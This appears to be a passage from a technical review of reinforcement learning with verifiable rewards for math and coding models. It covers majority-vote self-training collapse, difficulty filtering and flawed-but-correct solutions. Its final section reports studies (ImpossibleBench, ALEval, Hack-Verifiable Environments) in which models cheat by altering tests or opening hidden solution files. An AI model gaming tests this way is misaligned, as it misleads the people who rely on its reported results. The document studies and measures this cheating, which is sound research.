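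*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual mathematics problems through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models got worse on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they had not solved before. Most of the losses were in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

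On the problems where Llama lost accuracy or ended up always wrong, the right answer had won about 58% of the early votes. By the last third of training, it won almost none. Lin and colleagues call the period before this loss the extinction window. They track it with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. The flip rate is high while answers compete and drops once one answer dominates. Accuracy visibly falls only after that drop. A trainer can compute the flip rate without reference answers.

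Lin and colleagues call these problems "degraded", which probably overstates the loss. Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% with TTRL. If the model had ended up failing every attempt on 53.8% of the problems, it could have scored at most 46.2%. Either it still solved many of the degraded problems some of the time, or the 52.1% and 53.8% figures come from different points in training.

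### Rise, collapse and the number of problems

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-MATH-17K, rewarding the most common answer at first worked as well as rewarding the true answer. Later, the model's attempts increasingly gave the same answer while accuracy fell. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty or the number of attempts changed when this happened, but accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

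In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern with the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the same problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached. After the collapse, the model responded to almost any question with near-random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the highest possible reward because every vote is unanimous. It is also hard to undo, since unanimous groups give no update.

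Other rewards based only on the model's own certainty fail in different ways. He et al. found that rewarding an attempt's total probability led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained a model on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, using 600 updates of 32 problems each for every subset. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Too much repetition can't be the cause, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest. He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises isolated answers and otherwise changes little. After 600 updates, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as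 far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed explanation. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has a parameter of its own, and one shared parameter moves the answers to all problems in the same direction, as a general preference for one answer would. With N problems, each private parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one collects signal from every problem. A small chance tilt in the shared parameter changes some votes, and those votes reward the tilt. This continues until the model has settled on answers to the individual problems. More problems make that settling slower and leave the tilt more time to grow. Collapse sets in above roughly

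N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the size of the first tilt, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and G is larger for a model that starts out less certain.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 540 problems. This is close to the range He and colleagues found, but the match means little because Ding chose λ freely. An experiment on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gives better evidence. The network learned to compare sums of digits by training on its own votes. It never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared direction, but it collapsed in nearly every run once Ding added a strong one back. Forecasts of collapse based on measurements of the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than a forecast that always predicted collapse.

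### Why wrong votes can still raise accuracy

If training only amplified existing preferences, wrong labels should never help. He et al. tested this on 25 problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, rewarding low entropy instead of using a vote. For 22 problems, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

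A second experiment is harder to explain. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the attempts. They trained the model on these problems using votes among eight attempts. In the first few steps, one or two votes happened to be right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy still rose on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

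He and colleagues attribute this to the local memorising described above, which can explain why the model didn't collapse, but not why it improved. They also report that training on single problems with mostly wrong labels led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. These were the same two it had begun to solve in the 25-problem experiment. The model was evidently close to solving them already, so almost any sharpening might have been enough.

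Some of the 32 majority answers marked wrong may have been right. For *Magistral*, Mistral treated strong agreement on an answer that differs from the reference answer as a sign that the reference is faulty, and the selection rule here picks out such cases. He and colleagues do not report checking the references. A few faulty references could account for part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

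Wilson and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on comparing voted labels with true answers on the same attempts. Each update changes parameters that all problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest of the batch accounted for nearly all of the remainder. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

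To see why, suppose a batch has 256 problems, 100 of them with wrong labels. Suppose also that the true push for each problem includes a part of length 1 that is the same for all problems, and that each wrong label adds an error of length 10 in an unrelated direction. The shared parts add up to 256. The errors partly cancel, so their combined length is only about √100 × 10 = 100. With four times as many problems and wrong labels, the shared part grows to 1,024 and the combined error to only about 200.

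Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct scores and measuring the cosine between the corrupted update and the true one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the corrupted update points partly the opposite way. The reported cosines include a correction for sampling noise that can push them slightly above 1.

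| Scores reversed | At random | By a common rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Errors from majority voting behaved like the random errors. On all five models, the average voting update pointed in the same direction as the average true update, within measurement error. This result should not hold if a model drops the carry in every multiplication, because the wrong labels would then all contain the same mistake.

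The main comparison leaves out groups in which every attempt gets the same true score, including every all-wrong group. The paper's appendix adds them back for Qwen3-4B-Base. The voting update then grows from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the true update, and the part of it perpendicular to the true update grows from 0.43 to 0.75. By Pythagoras' theorem, the part in the direction of the true update must also have grown, from about 1.06 to 1.44. Nearly all of the increase must come from all-wrong groups, because voting gives no signal when all attempts are right.

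So even attempts that agree on a wrong answer seem to share something useful with correct ones, most likely their form. They have at least finished and stated a result, which a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's attempts had not done when training began. In the run with true answers, the share of attempts with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps, while the share of correct votes stayed at about 34%. Better form would also explain the gains from the 32 wrongly labelled problems. Wilson and colleagues add that Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so results from these models need particular caution.

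Form doesn't explain everything, however. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes for 20 steps on DeepScaleR, then tested it on level-5 MATH problems outside the training data. The vote had been wrong on 66 of these problems before training. Afterwards it was right on 13 of them (20%), about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. Lin and colleagues found a rate of 0.7%, though the two studies define success differently. Lin and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the same test problems, which gives an error on one problem time to build up, while Wilson and colleagues kept moving to new ones.

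Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on voted answers. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with voted ones. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose by 9.9 points with true answers but only 2.6 with voted ones. Training on voted answers thus achieved nearly the full gain in how consistently the model gives its most common answer, but only about a quarter of the gain in how often that answer is right.

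### Remedies

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. Stopping there preserves the early gains, but it still requires some known answers, and it doesn't correct problems where a wrong answer has already become the stable majority.

Another option is to take the votes from an earlier checkpoint and keep them fixed. If the model then starts giving the same answer to every question, the labels don't change to match, so that answer is wrong under most of them. But fixed labels also can't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues relabelled a batch at step 20 with votes from the untrained model. The old votes were right on 33% of the problems, compared with 35% for current votes. Yet they produced only 63% of the useful part of the true update, compared with 98% for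 current votes, so a label's usefulness evidently depends on more than its accuracy.

Fixed labels also don't prevent collapse if training goes on too long. He and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, scored them with a single vote per problem, and kept those scores fixed for 1,024 updates. Agreement with the labels reached 100%, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. They made the test deliberately extreme by reusing the attempts as well as the labels. Fresh attempts might have delayed the collapse.

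Some methods still use voting but rely on it less. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a positive label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. In the group of eight above, three votes might not be enough, and 308 would then get no reward. The negative labels are riskier because penalising uncommon wrong answers can make the most common wrong answer more probable, as the four-answer example in the previous section showed.

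Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to adjust training. While a problem's label keeps changing, the method reduces rewards and gives a small reward to any answer other than the label that has at least a quarter of the votes. Once one answer dominates a problem on which several had competed, it skips some of the updates. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and includes SCOPE, an earlier method that weights votes by the model's confidence in each step.

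| Model | Before training | TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard also cut the share of degraded problems for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%. The gains over TTRL are moderate, and Lin and colleagues say the method works best on problems the model initially solves 30% to 70% of the time. It helps little when every attempt in a group is wrong. In the example, it would protect a second wrong answer, 398, because that is the only other answer with a quarter of the votes.

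The program needs evidence from outside the vote to reject a unanimous wrong answer. Some methods check the voted answer with external tools. A calculator would reject 308, but it could also have solved the problem without a vote. Tools are more useful where checking an answer is easier than finding it. He et al. tried this idea without a tool on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, and these judgments served as the reward. The judgments became less accurate early in training as the model learned to exploit them, but they later recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%. The untuned version of the same model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the instruction to check, so a model's own judgment is a fragile substitute for an external check.

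Formal proof is the strongest check. JURY-RL takes a vote among the attempts as before, but rewards the winning answer only if a computer-checked proof confirms it. No valid proof exists that 17 × 24 is 308, so the answer with the dropped carry would earn no reward however many attempts agreed on it. The check can still fail if the problem is mistranslated into formal language, because a proof of the mistranslated statement could confirm a wrong answer.

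Failing to find a proof, however, doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Checking a proof takes seconds, as He and colleagues note, but finding one can take a mathematician weeks or years. On hard problems, the proof search may fail even for correct answers, so those attempts get no reward. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, a perfect proof check keeps the model from learning 308, but it still has no correct attempt to learn from.

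## Easy, medium and hard problems trained separately: what removing the hard ones changes

A problem that the model never solves uses up attempts, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from it. Many developers therefore drop such problems before training. Whether that helps depends on what the model would have learned from them. Several groups have tested this by training separate models on easy, medium and hard problems.

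### Sorting by eight attempts

The most detailed of these tests is in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Before training each model, the researchers had it attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH eight times. They classed a problem as easy if all eight attempts were right and hard if none were. They then trained the model on each class separately, using GRPO with groups of eight, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

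The study first set aside 190 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 512 attempts were all right or all wrong. In a run on just these problems, the KL penalty was the main influence on the model, as expected. With them removed, "hard" is meant to cover problems that the model failed eight times out of eight but can solve occasionally. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 would fit, since the model would fail all eight attempts 92% of the time but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 512.

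The paper's appendix defines medium problems as those with both right and wrong attempts, but its main text defines them as all problems with at least one right attempt, which includes the easy ones.

The table gives the average score on the five benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
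| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

Training on hard problems alone barely improved the smallest model and left the other two slightly worse than before. Medium problems gave the best result for all three, though for the DeepSeek model this only equalled no training. The paper reports that training on easy and medium problems together consistently beat training on the full set, but it shows this comparison only in a chart. If the main text's definition applies, the medium row is that comparison.

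The lead over the full set is small. One more correct answer out of AIME's 30 raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, more than the smallest model's lead of 0.45. Another table in the same paper lists that model's full-data run at 36.7 instead of 37.6. So hard problems are a poor training set by themselves, but leaving them in an ordinary mixture seems to lower the average by a point at most.

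The trend is clearer when the problems are sorted more finely. The researchers also trained on all problems that the model had failed once, twice or four times in a row. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score fell from 42.0 after one failure to 39.2 after two, 37.7 after four and 35.4 after eight. The smaller Qwen model's average also declined steadily, although its scores on individual benchmarks moved up and down. Stricter sorting also leaves fewer problems, and because the total number of attempts was the same in every run, the model saw each remaining problem more often. That repetition may have caused some of the decline.

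Two studies in other fields also suggest that training on harder problems gives weaker results. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) trained a model to locate, in an image, the object a person intends to use. The model reached 64.5% accuracy after 500 updates when trained on randomly chosen examples, and 61.7% when trained only on examples that the starting model had failed. *QUBRIC* (2026) scores open-ended answers against lists of criteria. Training on problems with pass rates of 10–30% gave weaker results on two of three tests than training on problems with pass rates of 20–50%, but the harder set had only 3,500 examples, compared with 8,000 in the other.

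### One problem at a time

Averages over a whole class can hide large differences between problems. The main study therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each class, in 30 separate runs. The table groups the results, with averages calculated from the five benchmark scores listed for each run. The original model's average here is 31.1.

| Training problem | Runs | Share of right attempts at the start | Average score | Lowest to highest |
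|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 0.70–0.88 | 35.1 | 33.4–36.2 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.59–0.81 | 35.5 | 33.9–37.6 |
| Hard, eventually solved | 7 | 0.00–0.43 | 32.9 | 26.0–39.8 |
| Hard, still unsolved at the end | 3 | 0.00 | 31.9 | 31.2–33.1 |

Every run on an easy or medium problem improved the model. Training on the three hard problems that stayed unsolved left its performance close to the original. The other seven hard problems had very uneven effects. Two of them lowered its average score below the original model's, and the worst cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.0% to 48.0%.

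The best of the 30 runs also used a "hard" problem and reached 39.8, higher than training on the entire set. But the model already solved that problem in 43% of its attempts when training began. At that rate, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 90 tries, so the problem was probably misclassified. Without that run, the runs on hard problems that the model learned to solve average 31.8, hardly better than no training. The easy and medium problems also differed little, with average starting success rates of 81% and 73%, and eight attempts are too few to tell such problems apart.

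It is also odd that training on one problem can help more than training on 7,500. Much of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers. On Minerva, one of the five benchmarks, the original model scored 16.2%. All 27 runs in which the model earned rewards scored at least 21.7%, including the run that sharply lowered the MATH-500 score. Training on the three unsolved problems left the Minerva score between 16.5% and 18.4%. Since nearly any reward brings this improvement, the model probably isn't learning new mathematics. The improvement also raises the damaged models' average scores, which makes them look better than they are.

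The researchers also used KL divergence to measure how far the model moved from its original version. They plotted three runs, one each on an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The model earned a high reward on the hard problem only after moving much further than it did on the other two. The researchers take this as a sign that reward on a hard problem may reflect a shortcut.

Some of the extra movement is unavoidable, however. Suppose the original model solves a problem with probability p and the trained model always solves it. The smallest change that achieves this keeps only the correct attempts and divides their probabilities by p, so that they add up to 1. Each remaining attempt is then 1/p times as likely as before, and the KL divergence on that problem is

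log(1/p).

For p = 0.8 this is 0.22, and for p = 0.001 it is 6.9, about 30 times as much. A model would have to change a lot to learn a hard problem, even if it learned by sound reasoning. Hard problems can therefore change the model more than easy ones, for better or worse.

### What the model gets rewarded for

The paper's clearest example of harm is a geometry problem about parallel lines and a labelled angle of 130°. One attempt contained only the boxed answer, 40, which was correct, so the verifier accepted it. When the researchers trained the model on this problem alone, its solutions to other problems shrank from an average of 511 tokens to 46 in 58 updates. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 updates, before accuracy fell, so a trainer could use solution length as an early warning.

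The paper's GRPO formula may have made this worse. It averages the update over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in a ten-token answer counts 50 times as much as a token in a 500-token solution with the same advantage.

The appendix lists further faults, including misread goals, missing final steps, arithmetic errors and inconsistent number formats. These examples are weaker evidence about rewards because they are simple word problems, while the training runs used MATH, and because most of the printed attempts end in answers that differ from the reference, so the verifier would have rejected them. They mainly show why a problem can look hard. In one, a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks for the total cost. The model correctly answers $574, but the reference is $41, the cost for a single day, so the model can earn a reward only with a wrong answer.

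*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also examines the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into features, many of which respond to recognisable kinds of text. Training on single medium problems strengthened features for working steps such as "substituting" and "simplifying", while training on single hard problems strengthened features for connecting words such as "therefore" and "so". The result for hard problems would fit a model that learns to write text that looks like reasoning, but the paper shows only a few selected features, and connecting words also appear in sound solutions.

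### Why luck matters more on hard problems

Suppose one attempt at 17 × 24 calculates 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58, then adds them to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. If the other seven attempts fail, this one gets an advantage of +2.65, as explained in the section on GRPO. The update then reinforces both wrong products. An attempt that correctly finds 340 and 68 but drops the carry when adding them gets −0.38.

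Such accidents can happen on any problem, but on easy ones sound solutions outnumber them. Let s be the probability of a sound correct attempt and g the probability of a lucky one. Among the attempts that earn a reward, the lucky share is

g / (s + g).

With g = 0.01, luck accounts for 2% of the rewarded attempts when s is 0.5, half of them when s is 0.01, and 91% when s is 0.001. The verifier works equally well in all three cases, but a reward is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems because sound solutions are so rare there.

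This suggests that hard problems the model solves by luck can do real damage, because a lone success has such a large advantage. Those it never solves mostly waste computation, as the three unsolved single-problem runs show. But the single-problem runs exaggerate the danger. In one pass through MATH, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If the single-problem runs filled each batch of 128 with copies of one problem, as the settings suggest, the model made about 59,000 attempts at it over 58 updates. That would give even a very rare lucky success many chances to occur and then spread, with no other problems to counteract it.

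### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Lucky successes are common even outside the hardest problems. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (*FAPO*, 2025) call a correct attempt a flawed positive if at least one of its steps is logically invalid. They used Qwen3-32B to check three models' correct attempts on DAPO-MATH-17K, and it classified 20% to 40% as flawed. The share was highest on problems the model rarely solved, as the formula above would predict. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose, but the flawed share of its correct attempts stayed near 30%.

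In a first experiment, Ding and colleagues scored attempts as wrong if they reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at the start than with ordinary rewards but ended higher. They conclude that rewarding such attempts helps early in training, when the model can produce few sound solutions, but holds it back later by reinforcing flawed reasoning.

The FAPO method treats flawed attempts differently as the model improves. A correct attempt scores 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong attempt scores −1. The average score of a group is the share of sound attempts minus the share of wrong ones, so a flawed attempt scores above average exactly when wrong attempts outnumber sound ones.

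| Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Average score | Effect on flawed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | More probable |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.25 | Less probable |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | −0.875 | More probable |

The last row is the typical case on a hard problem, and FAPO gives no protection there. The flawed attempt scores 0.875 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.331, so its advantage is again 2.65. Halving the gap between the flawed attempt and the failures doesn't change the advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which halves too. The update would disappear only if the flawed attempt were scored −1, like the others.

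FAPO still improved the model overall, raising Qwen2.5-32B's average over six benchmarks from 51.0 to 54.8. The flawed share of correct attempts fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing is easier. Ding and colleagues measured these shares with Qwen3-32B, which had also labelled the training data for FAPO's smaller flaw detector, so the measurements are somewhat biased towards the method. Human reviewers also found fewer flaws on GPQA-Diamond, in ten of 20 correct attempts before and seven of 20 after, but these samples were very small.

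The evidence that flawed successes eventually do harm is stronger than the evidence that a model needs them at first. The 7B model scored 32.1 without FAPO, 36.8 with the standard version and 39.6 with a version meant to start discouraging flawed successes sooner. Two of the penalty values listed for these tests don't match the paper's formula, so the exact settings are uncertain.

A simple filter that keeps every problem with at least one right answer in eight attempts will keep many that the model can only guess. On a four-option question, random guessing gets at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time. The filter also discards 43% of the problems that the model solves with sound reasoning one time in ten. In programming, a model can succeed by deliberately exploiting the tests, which the next section covers.

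### The case for keeping hard problems

The results so far mostly measure how often a single attempt is right. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead count the problems a model can solve at least once in 128 attempts. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves another, while model B solves them 60% and 5% of the time. Model A has the higher average accuracy, 45% against 32.5%, but with 128 attempts at each problem, model B will almost certainly solve both.

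Nguyen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the whole MATH training set. They removed the problems that the trained model never solved, sorted the rest by how often it solved them in 64 attempts, and trained separate models on the easy and hard parts. Their hard problems are therefore ones the model can learn to solve. The table gives the share of test problems solved within 128 attempts, after 512 updates.

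| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Of the three training sets, the hard problems gave the best result on every benchmark. But compared with the original model, training on them gained only 1.1 points on OlympiadBench and one problem on MATH-500, and lost a little on Minerva. Each setting was run only once, so gains this small could be chance. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the hard set again did better than the full set on all three benchmarks, but the trained model scored below the original by 3.2 points on OlympiadBench and 2.2 on MATH-500. The table is stronger evidence that training on hard problems preserves what the model could already solve than that it expands the range of problems the model can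 solve.

The evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve comes from problems that the original model failed in every attempt. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 updates, the share of these problems that the model solved within 128 attempts kept rising. The original model would have solved some of them in a fresh set of attempts, without any training. But training on the full set of problems did not produce the same improvement, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the rise.

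Over the same long run, the model's average accuracy fell on MATH-500 problems that it had once found easy. The total number of problems it could solve also fell, because the newly solved problems were fewer than the ones it could no longer solve.

They attribute both effects to what they call primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on whatever the model learned first. They demonstrated it with a small image-recognition network whose first round of training included many images of some classes and few of others. Training this network with GRPO on the rare classes at first increased the number of images it could get right, but the gain disappeared as the network forgot the common classes. A network that started from random parameters showed no such loss.

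Published language models showed a related pattern. Reinforcement learning had changed them so little that a linear approximation, which assumes outputs change in proportion to parameter changes, closely reproduced their behaviour. The same approximation failed badly for models fine-tuned on written solutions. Nguyen and colleagues infer that RLVR mostly reuses abilities the model already has, which favours easy problems. Learning hard problems requires larger changes, which put existing abilities at risk.

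These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The main study ran for about 58 updates and measured mostly single-attempt accuracy, which suits problems that the model already solves fairly often. Nguyen and colleagues trained for much longer and excluded problems that stayed unsolved. A developer who wants reliable answers to ordinary questions loses little by dropping hard problems, but one who wants the model to solve new problems probably needs some of them. Mixing in easy problems might limit the forgetting, but it has its own drawback, described in the section on POPE.

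Another way to keep a hard problem is to supply its answer and ask for one of the numbers in the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this method, which turns "What is 17 × 24?" into "17 × z is 408; what is z?" Rewriting the hard problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 31.9 to 36.9, about the same as training on the full set. It also produced up to two new questions for every number in the original, so the model had more to train on. However, the hidden numbers are often easy to guess. In the paper's example, an algebra problem whose answer is 9/2 turns into questions whose answers are 2 and 1.

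### Filters in published training reports

Developers sort problems by difficulty in broadly similar ways but treat the hardest ones differently. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) and *VeriGraph* (2026) remove every problem that the model failed to solve in a handful of attempts. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a large open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, postpones such problems. Training starts with moderately difficult problems and later switches to ones that the model failed to solve in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512.

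| Report | Attempts per problem | Model that sorts | Problems kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | 5 | Last version before reinforcement learning | Pass rate above 0 and up to 0.8 (mathematics) |
| *VeriGraph* | 8 | Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | Pass rate from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| *GLM-4.5*, second stage | 512 | Not stated | No success in 8, at least one in 512 |

The number of attempts matters as much as the threshold. With five attempts, a filter that requires one success will remove 59% of the problems with a pass rate of 0.1. With 512 attempts, it will keep nearly all problems with a pass rate of 0.01 and about 40% of those with a pass rate of 0.001. This requires up to 512 attempts per problem, though sampling can stop at the first success if the developer only needs to know that the pass rate isn't zero.

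*GLM-4.5* tested its switch to harder problems on a smaller experimental model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off when training stayed with moderate problems and kept rising when it switched. This suggests that it is best to save hard problems until the model has learned what it can from easier ones. The report also restricts the second stage to problems with verified answers, which deals with cases like the $41 pill bill but does not rule out lucky guesses. If the model can guess an answer one time in a hundred, 512 attempts will almost certainly include a correct guess.

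Other recipes keep unsolved problems from the start. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples problems evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80% and pairs each with a known good solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model three rounds of 256 attempts at each problem and argues for training on problems whose first success comes after the 32nd attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, filters problems by difficulty for its reasoning model but not for its Instruct model.

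Difficulty ratings made only once, before training, also go out of date. A problem removed at the start stays out even if its pass rate would later have risen from 0.01 to 0.2 because the model learned from other problems. Some developers therefore measure difficulty again during training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters the remaining problems again with newer versions of the model as training proceeds. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) starts with difficulty ratings from several models and human experts, then updates them with the results of the attempts made during training.

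Past pass rates are a less reliable guide to a problem's current difficulty than new attempts. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), many problems that looked suitable from their past pass rates had become too easy by the time the model returned to them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids most of the sampling by training a separate program to predict difficulty from the question alone. It used half as much computation as *DAPO* with dynamic sampling. But the predictor sometimes rejected problems that the model could have learned from, and filtering too aggressively lowered accuracy.

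## Coding tasks where only cheating passes the tests

A model can get past a verifier with a lucky guess. In programming, it can also learn to pass the tests without doing the task, for instance by altering them instead of fixing the bug. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The same cheat can work on hundreds of tasks, while a lucky guess rarely helps with any other problem.

### The honest share of rewarded attempts

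The calculation for lucky answers also works for cheating. If an attempt passes honestly with probability p and by cheating with probability h, the honest share of the rewarded attempts is

p / (p + h).

If the model cheats successfully on 1% of attempts (h = 0.01) and honestly solves a hard task on 0.1% (p = 0.001), about 9% of its passing attempts are honest. On a broken task, no honest attempt can pass, so p is zero and none of the passing attempts are honest, however rarely the model cheats.

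If every attempt at a broken task fails, the task just wastes computation. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of cheating successfully (h = 0.01), about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one successful cheat. When there is exactly one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. Filters can make this worse. Dynamic sampling discards the groups in which every attempt failed and keeps those in which a cheat succeeded. A filter that keeps any task with at least one success in 512 attempts would keep more than 99% of these broken tasks.

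The honest share also changes during training. Suppose the model has three options on a task (an honest solution, a cheat and a failure), each with its own adjustable score. The average update then changes log(h / p) at a rate proportional to

(h − p) × (1 − p − h),

so whichever kind of success is more common at the start pulls further ahead. If p starts at 0.001 and h at 0.01, the honest share drops from 9% to about 1% by the time half of all attempts pass, and to about 0.1% when 99% pass. Meanwhile the score that the trainer sees keeps rising. In a real model, training on other tasks changes both probabilities too, so the outcome is less certain.

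### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating with tasks for which p is zero by design. They took 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written task. For a function that multiplies two numbers, one version of the change would require 17 × 24 to return 409, and the other would require it to return both 408 and 409. For the bug reports, the researchers also dropped any altered test that the original repair could still pass. They told the models to follow the written task and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass reveals cheating.

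These results are dated, but they show how much cheating depends on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug reports with one altered test result, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with the same kind of change. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. When GPT-5 was able to flag a faulty task and stop, its cheating on bug reports with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

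*ALEval* tested six later models on the 103 contradictory LiveCodeBench problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92% of them, GPT-5.4 81% and GLM-5.1 76%, while Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each passed 5% or less. The figure for GPT-5.4 doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because a change of instructions moved GPT-5 from 92% to 1%. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the three models with high rates almost always admitted it. *ALEval* takes this as a sign that they had misunderstood the task rather than set out to deceive, but a training program would reward the attempt in either case.

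In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Do models cheat more on harder tasks?

An honest solution never passes in ImpossibleBench, so the benchmark can't show how cheating changes as honest success becomes less likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of tasks that have honest solutions. They planted loopholes in text games and a simulated file system, and a program recorded each time a model used one. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty. In most combinations of model and game, the share of games with cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

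Each combination of model, game and level was played only ten times, so any single result is rough, but the trend held across quite different puzzles. The program also counted every time a model opened a hidden solution file as cheating, which may include some harmless looking around. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

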